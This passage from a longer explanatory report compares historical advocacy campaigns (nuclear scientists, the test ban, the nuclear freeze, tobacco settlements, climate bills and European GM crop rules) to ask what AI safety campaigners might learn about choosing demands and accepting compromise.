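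The Future of Life Institute also depends unusually little on annual grants. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin gave it cryptocurrency worth about $665 million. An organisation with that much money can demand a ban without worrying about next year's funding. The institute called for safety research and broad principles before the gift and for a pause two years after it, but ChatGPT was released in between, so we can't tell from the timing whether the money made it bolder.

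Grant records could help show whether funding changes what groups ask for. Researchers could compare groups' requests before and after their first large grant, and do the same for similar groups that were turned down. If the funded groups moved towards the donor's view and the others didn't, the money probably changed their views, or at least their public statements. If neither moved, donors were choosing groups that already agreed with them. The study would be more useful if someone began collecting the statements now, because Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026 and its early investors and employees may soon have much more to give away.

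## How did campaigns against nuclear weapons choose their demands?

People have feared since 1945 that nuclear weapons could end civilisation. Large numbers of Americans have turned that fear into a specific demand on their government three times. Those campaigns are over, so historians can compare what each one asked for with what it got, which nobody can do yet for campaigns about AI.

### The atomic scientists, 1945 to 1947

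In June 1945 a committee of seven scientists from the Manhattan Project, the American atomic bomb programme, warned the government that a surprise atomic attack on Japan would set off an arms race. The committee, chaired by the physicist James Franck, proposed first demonstrating the bomb somewhere uninhabited, in front of observers from other countries. In August the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki without a demonstration.

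After losing the argument in private, many of the Manhattan Project's scientists took it to the public. In 1946 Albert Einstein said that scientists must carry the facts about atomic energy to "the village square". The sociologist David Meyer argues in *How to Save the World* that movements against nuclear weapons usually grow this way, because experts who are losing a dispute inside government have a reason to bring in outsiders. He suspects that they do it more from desperation than from faith in democracy.

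The scientists largely agreed that other countries would soon have the bomb and that there was no good defence against it. They concluded that countries had to control the technology jointly, but disagreed about how. Einstein wanted a world government and others hoped for an international agency with power over uranium mines and reactors, but Congress could not enact either.

The May-Johnson bill, introduced in October 1945, gave the Manhattan Project's scientists a more immediate target. Drafted by the War Department, it would have put atomic energy under a part-time commission on which serving military officers could sit, and imposed long prison sentences for breaches of secrecy. Some of the project's most famous scientists, including Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi, supported it at first, partly because they wanted a law quickly. Many of their younger colleagues were appalled. They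 formed associations at the project's laboratories, joined them into what became the Federation of American Scientists, and went to Washington to lobby. The bill stalled. In December Senator Brien McMahon introduced an alternative with a full-time civilian commission, and the federation backed it.

President Truman signed McMahon's bill in August 1946. By then, news of a Soviet spy ring in Canada had alarmed senators, who gave the military a formal advisory role and added penalties for leaking secrets, up to death. The scientists had won civilian control, but the law also included much of the secrecy they disliked.

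The demand for international control was much less successful. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the United Nations, proposed an international authority to control atomic energy, with no country able to veto punishments for violations. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working, but the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. Neither side gave way, and the talks had stalled by the end of 1947.

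In an article for the Kroc Institute, David Cortright, who directed a leading disarmament group in the 1980s, lists the campaign for civilian control among the movement's successes. The campaign succeeded, but it did little about the danger that had alarmed the scientists. The civilian commission took over in January 1947 and went on to produce America's nuclear arsenal, including the hydrogen bomb. Congress could grant civilian control by itself, but international control also needed Stalin's agreement.

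### The campaign against nuclear tests

This first wave of public concern lasted only a few years because, as Meyer explains, Americans came to fear the Soviet Union more than nuclear war. Nuclear tests revived the concern in the 1950s, when both superpowers were exploding hydrogen bombs in the open air and radioactive fallout was turning up in milk.

Pacifists wanted disarmament, by the United States alone if necessary. A ban on nuclear tests was a much smaller demand, but it addressed radioactive fallout, a harm any parent could understand, and governments could detect large atmospheric explosions from far away. People could also support a ban without agreeing on what should come next.

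In 1957 peace groups set up two organisations to campaign against nuclear testing. The National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE) bought newspaper advertisements and lobbied politicians. The Committee for Nonviolent Action preferred civil disobedience, and one of its members, the former naval officer Albert Bigelow, tried to sail a small boat into the American test zone in the Pacific. According to Meyer, the two groups divided the work deliberately, to limit competition between them and, they hoped, to achieve more. Kleidman suggests that the older groups didn't just expand because an organisation built to survive quiet years with a small staff may be unable to absorb a rush of volunteers.

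Within a year SANE had about 25,000 members. Its worst quarrel was over who could belong. In 1960 Senator Thomas Dodd claimed that communists had infiltrated the group, and its leaders responded by barring them. Several prominent pacifists resigned and some local chapters broke away, although they still wanted a test ban as much as the remaining members did.

Negotiators failed to agree on a complete test ban because they disagreed about how many inspections to allow. Scientists couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to inspect about seven suspicious sites a year, and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. In August 1963 the two countries and Britain signed a narrower treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water but left underground tests legal.

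The test ban treaty gave parents worried about fallout in milk nearly everything they wanted, but it did much less for people who had seen a ban as a step towards disarmament. Meyer notes that the number of tests rose after the treaty. SANE lost members, and by 1965 it was organising marches against the war in Vietnam. Campaigning on fallout had recruited people very effectively, but many of them had no strong reason to stay once fallout was under control.

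The campaign against antiballistic missiles, which were meant to shoot down incoming weapons, also brought together people with different aims. Meyer reports that some opponents wanted to stop the missiles to preserve deterrence, since a country that could defend itself might be readier to attack. Others saw stopping them as a first step toward ending the arms race. Both groups could welcome the 1972 treaty that strictly limited such missiles, but peace activists found it hard to boast about a treaty that kept the threat of mutual destruction in place.

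### Why the freeze was bilateral

In 1979 Randall Forsberg, a defence researcher, was looking for a goal that America's peace groups could share. According to the historian Lawrence Wittner in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, she first proposed a nuclear freeze and an end to military intervention abroad. She had dropped the call to end intervention by December, when she addressed Mobilization for Survival, the coalition whose local members had got it to oppose nuclear power as well as weapons.

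The activists Forsberg addressed already had their own demands. According to Maar's *A Force to be Reckoned With*, the American Friends Service Committee, a Quaker organisation, had called for a unilateral freeze, and Mobilization for Survival had proposed a three-year moratorium on both nuclear weapons and nuclear power. Forsberg told the activists that most Americans would agree with them if they made their moratorium bilateral.

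In her four-page *Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race*, published in April 1980, Randall Forsberg asked the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. She argued that because the two arsenals were roughly equal, a freeze would preserve the balance, and deep cuts could follow.

The bilateral demand answered an objection that had defeated earlier campaigns. Meyer says governments had found it fairly easy to replace people's fear of nuclear war with fear of a nuclear-armed enemy. An American who distrusted the Soviet Union could still support a freeze that applied only if the Soviets stopped too. But activists were no longer asking for something their own government could do alone. They needed two governments to negotiate and verify an agreement, and a mass movement has little control over negotiations.

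Forsberg and a fellow activist drew up a plan for 1980 to 1984. They would win over peace groups first, then large organisations such as churches and unions, then Middle America, and only after that take the freeze into elections. The campaign chose St. Louis for its headquarters, although East Coast peace groups had offered to house it.

Supporters in western Massachusetts ignored the timetable and, to the dismay of the movement's leaders, put a nuclear freeze question on the ballot in November 1980. It passed in 59 of the 62 towns that voted on it, including 30 of the 33 that chose Ronald Reagan for president the same day.

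### Winning votes

| Who voted | When | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Towns in western Massachusetts | November 1980 | Passed in 59 of 62 |
| Vermont town meetings | March 1982 | Passed in 159 of 180 |
| States | Autumn 1982 | Passed in 9 of 10 |
| House of Representatives | May 1983 | Passed, 278 to 149 |
| Senate | Autumn 1983 | Rejected |

In June 1982, nearly a million people rallied in New York, in what was then the largest political demonstration in American history. About a third of the electorate could vote in that autumn's ballots, which were also held in 37 cities and counties. More than 18 million people voted and 60% were in favour, according to the Kroc Institute article. The ballots did not bind the federal government. Five polls in 1983 found average support of 72%.

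The organisers of California's Proposition 12 dropped one of their demands to win the vote. *The Role of Ideas* recounts that the first version called for a freeze and for moving money from nuclear weapons programmes to "human needs". When polls showed that it would fail, the organisers removed the part about money, and the measure passed by 52% to 48%.

The New York rally had used the slogan "Freeze the Arms Race—Fund Human Needs", so combining the two demands evidently didn't put off committed supporters, but undecided Californians were a different audience. The result agrees with Gamson's finding that groups with a single demand did better, though nobody knows how the longer version would have done after a full campaign. Removing the clause may also have lost the campaign some volunteers who cared more about hospitals than missiles.

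California's activists had collected more than 750,000 names to get the freeze on the ballot, but Harold Willens, who financed much of the campaign, made decisions in Los Angeles and expected everyone to follow them. Activists in the north of the state resented this. Maar reports that the campaign spent about $2 million on advertising, and that one activist thought this had come at the expense of local networks that could produce 100 letters at short notice. Such networks would have been useful the following year, when Congress considered the freeze.

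### Losing control of the demand

Senators Edward Kennedy, a Democrat, and Mark Hatfield, a Republican, announced a freeze resolution in March 1982. The House later passed a non-binding version that left the two superpowers to decide "when and how" to freeze. Within weeks, Congress approved money for the MX, a new missile with ten warheads. A politician could therefore please supporters of the freeze and still vote for a weapon that a real freeze would have stopped. In Maar's view, politicians used the freeze's popularity to win elections and watered down the idea in the process.

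White House staff also hoped to benefit from the freeze's popularity. Maar found a memo in which an aide argued that the administration had to adopt the language of a freeze to win over any significant part of the movement. Another official advised against mocking freeze supporters, because their beliefs might have a moral basis.

Reagan was less careful, claiming in November 1982 that "foreign agents" had helped to start the campaign. The chairman of the House Intelligence Committee said the FBI and CIA had no evidence that the Soviets were directing it. In March 1983, while the House was debating the freeze, Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan for a shield against nuclear missiles, which let him present himself as having a way out of the arms race. In September a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, which made Americans less inclined to trust the Soviet Union,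 whose cooperation a freeze required.

In 1984 the Democrats put the freeze in their platform. But their candidate, Walter Mondale, failed to make arms control a defining issue of the election, and Reagan won in a landslide.

Some opponents of nuclear weapons had always been skeptical of the freeze. In an article for Waging Nonviolence, an activist who had gone to jail for protests at a nuclear weapons laboratory recalled that his group distrusted the freeze campaign, which sometimes seemed more interested in halting the arms race than in abolishing it. Most of the group believed that because the United States had created nuclear weapons, it should dismantle its own regardless of what other countries did.

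Freeze campaigners also disagreed about methods. The freeze's leaders were seeking support from bishops, mayors and members of Congress, and were wary of civil disobedience. Some campaigners founded American Peace Test so that they could protest illegally at the Nevada Test Site. Its methods were more radical than the freeze's, but its demand, a ban on tests, was only one part of what the freeze had asked for. Cortright credits a campaign started by American Peace Test with persuading Congress to cut off money for nuclear tests in 1992, although by then the Soviet Union no longer existed and the tests were much easier to give up.

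Pacifists and the freeze campaign still worked together. One reader of the article, who interned at the pacifist War Resisters League in 1984, remembered pacifists complaining about the freeze while cooperating with it. Many of the campaign's local leaders were pacifists.

### What remained after 1984

After 1983 journalists paid the campaign much less attention, and in 1987 it merged with SANE. Meyer doesn't think fatigue among activists is enough to explain such a decline. In his account, large numbers of people protest when policy takes an alarming turn and critics feel shut out of government, so a government can weaken a movement by partly responding to it. When officials resume arms control and politicians take up the cause, a simple demand looks less urgent, and a broad coalition becomes harder to hold together as a result.

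Meyer (1993), in *Institutionalizing Dissent*, links the end of the freeze movement to the way American institutions divide power, a design that goes back to James Madison. By November 1983, more than 370 city councils and at least one chamber in each of 23 state legislatures had endorsed the freeze. Each endorsement was a victory for local activists, but none of these bodies had any authority over nuclear weapons.

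*American Peace Movement Organizations* (Colwell and Bond, 1994) reports on two surveys of American peace groups, taken as the movement shrank. More than 400 groups answered the first in 1988, and nearly 250 of them answered the second in 1992. The table gives the median for each kind of group.

| | 1988 | 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| Members, larger groups | 1,500 | 1,000 |
| Annual spending, larger groups | $85,000 | $110,700 |
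| Members, smaller groups | 63 | 45 |
| Annual spending, smaller groups | $6,250 | $2,800 |

Colwell and Bond treat these figures as evidence of a major decline, though median spending among the larger groups rose. The second questionnaire went only to groups that had answered the first, so the 1992 figures leave out groups that had closed. The decline was therefore probably worse than the table shows.

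The surviving groups also changed their goals. In 1988, both larger and smaller groups had the worldwide elimination of nuclear weapons among their top three goals. By 1992 neither did, while social justice was in the top three for both. The share of larger groups that took part in civil disobedience fell from 27% to 17%.

Marullo (1996), in *Frame Changes and Social Movement Contraction*, used the same surveys to study how the groups described the problem of peace. They had moved from bilateral ideas such as the freeze towards broader and more radical ones that put more emphasis on global interdependence. Marullo suggested that these ideas helped organisations keep going while the movement contracted.

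This would make sense even if the activists' private opinions had hardly changed. A campaign that needs a majority of voters has a reason to scale back its demand, as the Californians did, while a group with 45 members mainly has to keep those members interested. But some of the change happened simply because by 1992 there was no Soviet Union to negotiate a freeze with.

### Did the freeze change policy?

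Reagan never negotiated a freeze, and scholars still disagree about whether the campaign influenced the policies he pursued instead. Wittner thinks it did. In April 1982, weeks after Kennedy and Hatfield announced their resolution, Reagan began saying that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". In autumn 1983, he told Secretary of State George Shultz that if arms control remained an issue, he might go to the Soviet leader and propose eliminating all nuclear weapons.

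Wittner believes activists also influenced Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in March 1985. Gorbachev met leaders of the Western movement and said his new thinking drew on the conclusions of scientists, doctors and antiwar groups. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate their medium-range missiles, and in 1991 they signed a treaty to reduce their long-range weapons.

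The "zero option", one of the ideas behind the 1987 treaty, had been on protesters' banners before Reagan proposed it in November 1981. The Soviets would scrap their medium-range missiles, and the United States would not deploy its own in Europe. History News Network reports that on the evening of Reagan's proposal, Richard Burt of the State Department told the activist Mary Kaldor that the administration had got the idea from her movement's banners. Officials had adopted it to undercut their critics, and according to Maar, most observers thought it was meant to stall arms control. The banners were European, so this is evidence that protest in general had influence, rather than the freeze in particular.

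Other scholars give the movement little credit. Maar names J. Michael Hogan and Christian Peterson among those who argue against its influence, while Paul Lettow emphasises Reagan's own wish to abolish nuclear weapons. Another view is that American military strength won the Cold War. ZNetwork quotes George Bush as saying that if the country had listened to "all those nuclear freezers, we'd still have the Cold War today". But when Wittner presented his case at the Wilson Center, a retired American arms control negotiator and a former editor of the State Department's published records broadly accepted it, though they disagreed with him on important points.

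The evidence is strongest that the movement changed what Reagan said. His staff worried about the movement and discussed borrowing its language, and his own language softened before Gorbachev took office. The evidence that the movement led to the treaties is weaker. Gorbachev wanted agreements more than his predecessors had, and Reagan, who already disliked nuclear weapons, might have signed them without pressure at home. Cortright also credits a separate campaign with helping to reduce the planned number of MX missiles from 200 to 50. That claim is more plausible than most because Congress had to keep voting on the funding.

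Some people who wanted more than a freeze think Reagan's change of tone did harm. An essay from the Foreign Policy Association argues that he weakened the movement by embracing disarmament, and that people forgot about stopping the production of weapons and the materials for them. It adds that a global freeze might have kept India and Pakistan from becoming nuclear powers. A reader of the Waging Nonviolence article complained that the freeze had led Americans to accept arms control instead of disarmament.

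Meyer would judge a campaign by whether it pushed policy in the direction activists wanted, because even influential movements nearly always ask for more than they get. This is fairer than counting anything short of the full demand as failure. But if any step in the right direction counts, it is hard to imagine a large campaign failing, especially when much else was changing. A stricter test would be to identify specific decisions that officials made differently because of the campaign, and the Reagan administration's internal records are a good place to look for them.

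### Where the comparison with AI is weak

The bilateral freeze resembles proposals to pause AI if other companies or countries pause too. Both campaigns try to reassure people who fear a rival, but they differ in ways that make the freeze an uncertain guide for AI campaigns.

Nuclear weapons had already destroyed two cities, so voters in 1982 knew that the weapons existed and what they did to people, even if they thought the risk of war was low. Because no AI system has caused a comparable disaster, AI campaigners have to persuade people that the danger is possible at all. A serious AI accident could change that quickly.

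Governments built nuclear weapons and owned every warhead. If Reagan and the Soviet leadership had agreed to stop production, they could have ordered it, and satellites could have counted many of the missiles. Private companies develop most frontier AI, so a government that wanted to stop them would have to pass a law, enforce it and face opposition from the companies' investors and customers. Many people would also notice a halt to AI, whereas ending missile production would have taken away very little that ordinary people used every day.

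Some of the loudest warnings about AI come from the people who make it. Manhattan Project scientists likewise led the campaign of 1945, though the makers of the bomb didn't lead the freeze. The scientists had no business interest in the bomb, so it was harder to accuse them of seeking rules for their own profit. Amodei and Altman run companies that could gain or lose billions of dollars from the rules they propose. The AI company employees who endorsed Sanders and Casar's bill are closer to the atomic scientists, who also understood the technology better than most politicians and had little say in what their employer did with it.

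## What happened when other movements had to choose between compromise and their full demand?

Reagan's officials borrowed the language of the nuclear freeze, but they never offered the campaign a weaker version of it. Campaigners against smoking, climate change and genetically modified crops were offered specific compromises. In each field, people who agreed about the harm disagreed about whether to accept, and enough time has passed to see the results.

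### What the tobacco companies offered

In the mid-1990s, American states began suing the tobacco industry for the cost of treating smokers. On 20 June 1997 a group of state attorneys general and private lawyers announced a national settlement, which Congress would have to turn into law. *Tobacco Legislation in the 105th Congress* (Redhead and Austin-Lane, 1998) summarises its terms. The companies would pay $368.5 billion over 25 years and accept regulation by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). They would stop advertising outdoors and stop using human and cartoon figures, such as the Marlboro Man, in their advertisements. If the number of underage smokers didn't fall by 60% in ten years, they would pay fines of up to $2 billion a year.

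In return, the companies would escape the lawsuits that threatened them most. The settlement would end the states' cases and all class actions, in which many smokers sue together, and prohibit new ones. Smokers could still sue individually, but they couldn't seek punitive damages for the companies' past conduct. In any year, the industry would pay no more in damages than a third of its annual payment under the settlement, or about $5 billion once that payment reached $15 billion.

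Congress might not have been able to force the tobacco companies to limit their advertising. A federal judge had ruled that the FDA had no power to restrict it, and the companies could challenge any new law on free speech grounds. Under the settlement, they would sign contracts giving up their right to bring such a challenge, but they said they would do so only in exchange for legal protection.

Some of the terms were weaker than they appeared. Redhead and Austin-Lane estimate that the payments would have raised the price of a pack by about 62 cents, which might have cut underage smoking by up to 20%, a third of the target. Companies that missed the target could recover 75% of a fine by showing that they had taken reasonable steps. The settlement would also have barred the FDA from revising the new rules for five years except in extraordinary circumstances (National Center for Public Policy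 Research, *Tobacco Industry-State Attorneys General Settlement of June 20, 1997*, 1997).

### The quarrel over immunity

Matthew Myers of the National Center for Tobacco-Free Kids represented public health in the negotiations with the tobacco companies. According to Washington Monthly's *What Were They Smoking* (2001), he struggled with his conscience but saw a once-in-a-lifetime chance to win reforms. One group of critics, led by Stanton Glantz, a professor of medicine in San Francisco, wanted to bankrupt the industry and expected Congress to spoil any reform. Former surgeon general C. Everett Koop and former FDA head David Kessler, who also criticized Myers, thought Congress could pass a good law but kept pressing for a tougher one.

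Protesters picketed Myers's office with leaflets showing his face and accused him of selling out the public's health. They also falsely suggested that his group expected to make millions from administering the settlement.

Glantz's alternative, described in Multinational Monitor's *What's Good for Tabacco is Bad for Public Health* (1998), was for the states to settle or go to trial one at a time. Mississippi had settled first, with a clause entitling it to any better terms that a later state obtained, so when Florida won limits on advertising, billboards came down in Mississippi too. Florida's settlement capped its anti-smoking programme at two years. Texas, which settled next, insisted on at least two years, and then Minnesota won more money and stricter limits. One national settlement would have given campaigners a single chance to get the details right.

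He also thought the companies had a bigger advantage in Washington, where they could vastly outspend health groups, than in a town, where he argued their extra money soon stopped making much difference. His strategy was coherent, but it relied on lawsuits that other states could still lose, and no state settlement could give the FDA authority over cigarettes.

By early 1998 the health groups had formed two coalitions. Save Lives, Not Tobacco opposed any immunity and, by Public Citizen's count, grew to 347 groups, including the American Lung Association. ENACT, made up of 50 national health organisations, including Myers's group, was more willing to bargain. Public Citizen's president, Joan Claybrook (1998), argued that Congress could simply raise cigarette taxes if it wanted to reimburse the states.

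In February the Los Angeles Times (1998) reported that an announcement by health leaders had largely ended the split over immunity. But Myers and Koop both said they would still judge any bill as a whole, which left the original question open.

### How the McCain bill failed

Senator John McCain's bill began as a close copy of the settlement and became much tougher. The version the Senate debated would have raised cigarette prices by about $1.10 a pack over five years. It still banned lawsuits based on addiction and limited the industry's liability to $8 billion a year. As their legal protection shrank, the companies complained about the cost and withdrew their support.

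In 1998, senators who wanted a stronger tobacco law voted with senators who wanted none to keep alive an amendment that would remove the limit on tobacco companies' liability. The vote, on 21 May, was 61 to 37, according to California Healthline's *Senate Strips Big Tobacco Liability Provisions*. A press report in Media Awareness Project's *Tobacco Bill Suffers Setback Over Liability-Limit Vote* attributes the result to liberal Democrats, who were outraged at the companies, and conservative Republicans, who wanted to undermine the bill.

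Other amendments would have spent the money on tax cuts and drug enforcement. Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *ENACT Coalition Calls On Congress To Push For Restoration Of Public Health* (1998) complained that two of them diverted nearly all the funding away from programmes to reduce smoking, but ENACT kept supporting the bill. On 17 June, a Senate vote to end debate failed 57 to 42, three votes short of the 60 needed.

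Michael Pertschuk, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission who knew the campaigners well, described these events in *Smoke in Their Eyes* (2001). According to Publishers Weekly, he concluded that the industry and its allies in Congress had weakened the bill, but that the movement's own leaders struck the "killing blows" and threw away the opportunity of a lifetime.

Pertschuk's book is also a defence of Myers. In his review of the same title, *Smoke in their eyes*, Shatenstein notes that the book includes detailed accounts from the main figures except Glantz. He thinks it gives too little attention to Myers's decision to attend a secret meeting with the heads of Philip Morris and RJ Reynolds in April 1997. Many of Myers's former allies felt betrayed, and it was hard to persuade them to follow him afterwards. Glantz said health groups had agreed the previous October not to make a deal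 with the industry.

Glantz conceded part of Pertschuk's case in the 1998 interview. He saw nothing bad in the amended bill but thought distrust over immunity had kept health groups from uniting behind it. (He believed the Senate had removed immunity, though Redhead and Austin-Lane still listed the $8 billion limit in August.) A united movement might have won three more votes. But the House still had to act, and its Republican leaders were determined to scale back any tobacco bill. The Christian Science Monitor's *Defeat of Tobacco Bill* also cites party politics, regional disputes and the industry's advertising, so it is far from certain that unity would have produced a law.

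In November 1998 the four largest tobacco companies settled with the 46 states that hadn't already settled, for an estimated $206 billion over 25 years, according to the American Museum of Tort Law's *'98 Tobacco Settlement*. The companies accepted some limits on marketing, including a ban on billboards, but the settlement didn't provide for FDA regulation or for fines if too many teenagers kept smoking. Washington Monthly criticizes the states for spending most of the money on things like potholes and budget shortfalls.

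Even so, the companies raised prices to cover the payments, and the share of high school students who smoked fell from 36.4% in 1997 to 15.7% in 2013. This 57% decline was close to the target in the 1997 settlement, although it took sixteen years instead of ten. The settlement counted underage smokers differently, and higher taxes and smoking bans probably also contributed to the decline.

Givel and Glantz (2004), in *The "Global Settlement" with the Tobacco Industry*, compared the abandoned 1997 settlement with what campaigners had won since. They found that campaigners had won many of its policies anyway, and several stronger ones, but not FDA regulation. Glantz was assessing his own strategy, though other researchers can check which policies were adopted. It is harder to know what else campaigners would have won under the settlement, because it left states free to adopt stricter rules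 on smoking in public and sales to minors.

### Philip Morris supports regulation

In 1998 Glantz expected the Supreme Court to uphold the FDA's authority over tobacco. Two years later the Court ruled 5 to 4 that the agency had none, so only Congress could grant it. Congress did so in June 2009, with a law that Philip Morris and most of the large health groups supported.

As the market leader, Philip Morris had less to fear from marketing limits than smaller companies trying to take its customers. Its rivals called the bill the "Marlboro Monopoly Act". *Compromise or Capitulation?* (Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks, 2009) argues that even a perfect law would have helped Philip Morris by preserving the status quo, and that the company also hoped to shift responsibility for warning smokers to the government. David Sacks makes a similar accusation about Anthropic's proposals for AI.

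The 2009 law let the FDA reduce nicotine in cigarettes but not eliminate it, and prohibited the agency from banning cigarettes altogether. It banned sweet flavours but exempted menthol. States regained the power to restrict tobacco advertising but could not set their own product standards. Glantz and colleagues accept that some of these concessions did little harm. They object more strongly to giving tobacco companies non-voting seats on the FDA's scientific committee, and to requiring the agency to consider technical feasibility and smuggling. They expected companies to use those requirements in court.

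They also argue that the compromise was out of date. Its supporters had negotiated the basic terms when Republicans seemed likely to stay in power, then didn't ask for more after the 2008 election. AI safety groups could also have to decide whether to ask for more whenever a bill they negotiated under one Congress comes up again in the next.

The prediction about lawsuits proved fairly accurate. Cigarette companies fought the law's graphic warnings in court for more than a decade. The FDA proposed a ban on menthol cigarettes in 2022, but the government withdrew the proposal in 2025. Still, the agency had no authority to propose such a ban before 2009.

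### The climate bill of 2009

The US Climate Action Partnership bargained from the beginning. Ten companies, including General Electric and Duke Energy, founded it in 2007 with four environmental groups. They wanted Congress to adopt emissions trading (cap and trade) for greenhouse gases. They hoped to satisfy some of the likely opponents by agreeing on a plan before Congress wrote a bill.

Representatives Henry Waxman and Edward Markey drew heavily on that plan. Their bill would have cut emissions to 17% below 2005 levels by 2020 and 83% below by 2050. The government would initially have given away about 85% of the permits, many of them to electricity companies on behalf of their customers. The bill would also have taken away some of the Environmental Protection Agency's power to regulate greenhouse gases, so industry would have exchanged an existing legal threat for new rules, as with the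 tobacco settlement.

Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth opposed the bill. They thought the 2020 target was too weak, and they disliked the free permits and the fact that the agency would lose power. The bill passed the House by 219 votes to 212 in June 2009, but Senate leaders gave up on a climate bill in the summer of 2010 without a vote. BP, ConocoPhillips and Caterpillar had left the partnership by then. Even before they left, some of the partnership's companies belonged to trade associations that campaigned against the bill, so it couldn't deliver the support of business as a whole.

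In *Naming the Problem* (2013), the political scientist Theda Skocpol argued that environmental leaders had relied too much on insider bargaining. Republican politicians had turned against climate policy in the years before the vote, under pressure from conservative media, donors and activists. Concessions to companies could no longer win many Republican votes, and the environmental groups had no organised public to press senators in their home states.

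Skocpol's main comparison was with health care. Health reformers also bargained with industry, but they built a national network of unions and community groups that kept campaigning in the states. Congress passed health reform in March 2010. For the next attempt at climate legislation, Skocpol favoured a cap on emissions with the proceeds paid to citizens as equal dividends, because people would have a simple benefit to defend.

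Joe Romm, a climate blogger, replied that President Obama had failed to fight for the bill and that she had let him off too lightly. Other explanations for its defeat included the recession and the 60 votes needed in the Senate. Health reform passed under the same president, recession and Senate, so none of these explanations is enough by itself. But the comparison is imperfect because a carbon price divides Democrats by region. Senators from coal states have reasons to oppose it that don't apply to health insurance.

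A dividend was also not enough to win Republican support at the time. Democrat Maria Cantwell and Republican Susan Collins introduced a bill in December 2009 that would have returned most of the money to the public, but it never reached a vote. Skocpol could answer that nobody had built a movement behind the bill, so her proposal remains largely untested.

### A carbon tax that divided its supporters

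In Washington State, the economist Yoram Bauman tried to win over conservatives. He led the campaign for Initiative 732, a carbon tax on the November 2016 ballot. It would have started at $15 a ton, risen to $25 the next year and then increased slowly.

The initiative would have used the revenue to cut the state sales tax by one percentage point, almost abolish a business tax on manufacturers, and give up to $1,500 a year to each of about 400,000 low-income households. That left no money for clean energy or for neighbourhoods with the worst pollution.

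Unions, racial justice groups and many environmental organisations wanted to spend the money on those things. Some racial justice groups also objected that Bauman's campaign had written the measure without them. The state's budget office estimated that the initiative would cost the state about $800 million in revenue over six years, though its supporters disputed that figure. The Sierra Club's state chapter declined to support the initiative, and the state Democratic Party opposed it.

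About 41% voted for Initiative 732. In 2018 its critics put their own measure on the ballot, a carbon fee that would fund clean energy and aid to polluted communities. The left was much more united this time, but oil companies spent more than $30 million against the measure and only about 43% voted for it. The two votes suggest that division on the left wasn't the only obstacle in 2016, though the difference in opposition spending makes them hard to compare.

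In 2021 the state legislature adopted cap and trade instead, after Democrats gained control of both chambers. The law directed much of the revenue towards climate projects and polluted communities, as critics of the 2016 initiative had wanted. It also gave some industries free permits, and BP supported it. Front and Centered, a racial justice coalition that had declined to back Initiative 732, opposed the law. In 2024 about 62% of voters rejected an attempt to repeal it.

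The groups that withheld support from Initiative 732 in 2016 eventually got more of the spending they wanted, but the state had no carbon price until 2023. Their endorsement probably could not have added the nine percentage points the initiative needed to pass. If it could have, they gave up more than five years of a carbon tax by withholding it.

### Europe stops approving modified crops

In 1996, ships from the United States brought the first large deliveries of genetically modified soya to Europe, mixed with ordinary soya. That March, the British government had admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from infected beef, so many Europeans were already suspicious of official assurances about food.

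Consumer groups mainly wanted genetically modified crops labelled and shipped separately, so that people could choose what they ate. Greenpeace and other environmental groups wanted to keep the crops out of fields and shops altogether. Labels might satisfy people who worried about choice, but they didn't stop pollen from spreading.

The European Union offered partial labelling. A 1997 law required labels on new foods that differed from conventional ones, and a 1998 rule covered soya and maize products in which tests could detect modified DNA or protein. Highly refined oils could still be sold without labels. Austria and Luxembourg banned a genetically modified maize that the EU had approved. British supermarkets began removing modified ingredients from their own brands in 1998, and by the following spring the major chains had done so or promised to.

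The EU stopped approving new genetically modified crops in October 1998 and approved no more until May 2004. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block new approvals until the EU adopted stricter rules on labelling and on tracing modified products through the food supply. No law imposed this moratorium. Approvals normally needed broad support from national governments, and the European Commission chose not to push them through without it.

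The demands for labelling and a moratorium therefore reinforced each other. Governments that wanted better labelling withheld approval of new modified crops to get it, so campaigners who wanted no modified crops at all gained several years without new ones. In 2003 the EU adopted rules that extended labelling even to refined oils.

Harrison (2023), in *Efficacy of AI Activism*, estimates that protest made Europe's moratorium on genetically modified crops 30 to 50 percentage points more likely. This is a personal judgement by someone who has taken part in AI protests, and the effect of protest is hard to separate from the effects of the beef scandal, hostile newspapers and Green parties in government. European farmers grew only about 0.1 million hectares of modified crops in 2018, compared with more than 70 million in the United States. But many campaigners did not get their full demand, because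 Europe still imports large amounts of modified soya for animal feed, and shops don't have to label the resulting meat or milk.

Switzerland, which is outside the EU, voted on two versions of the demand. In 1998 about two-thirds of voters rejected an initiative against genetically modified animals, the release of modified organisms and related patents. In 2005 nearly 56% backed a five-year moratorium on growing modified crops, which parliament has repeatedly extended. The narrower demand did much better, though opinion may have changed in the seven years between the votes.

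A successful campaign can also be wrong about the danger. Major scientific reviews have found no evidence that approved modified foods are riskier to eat than conventional ones, so although the moratorium shows what campaigners can achieve, it isn't evidence for what they should demand.

### Does compromise win?

| Case | Offer | Industry's role | Who refused, and why | Immediate result | About ten years later |
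|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco settlement, 1997 | FDA regulation and $368.5 billion, in return for legal protection | Negotiated the deal, then withdrew | Glantz's camp rejected immunity; Koop and Kessler wanted tougher terms | The Senate blocked a bill; most states accepted a narrower settlement | Many of the policies in place, but no FDA regulation |
| Tobacco law, 2009 | FDA regulation with limits on the agency's powers | Philip Morris supported it; rivals opposed it | Glantz and others distrusted the company's role | Passed | FDA regulation in force, but menthol cigarettes still on sale |
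| Waxman–Markey, 2009 | A cap on emissions, with free permits | Some companies helped design it; others fought it | Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth thought it too weak | Passed the House, then failed | No national carbon price |
| Initiative 732, 2016 | A carbon tax that paid for tax cuts | Oil companies spent little against it | Racial justice, labour and environmental groups wanted the revenue spent differently | Lost, with 41% | A state cap on emissions that funds climate projects |
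| Modified crops in Europe, late 1990s | Approvals with partial labelling | Sought approvals and resisted separating crops | Environmental groups and several governments wanted stricter rules or no crops | No new approvals for more than five years | Strict labelling and very little cultivation |

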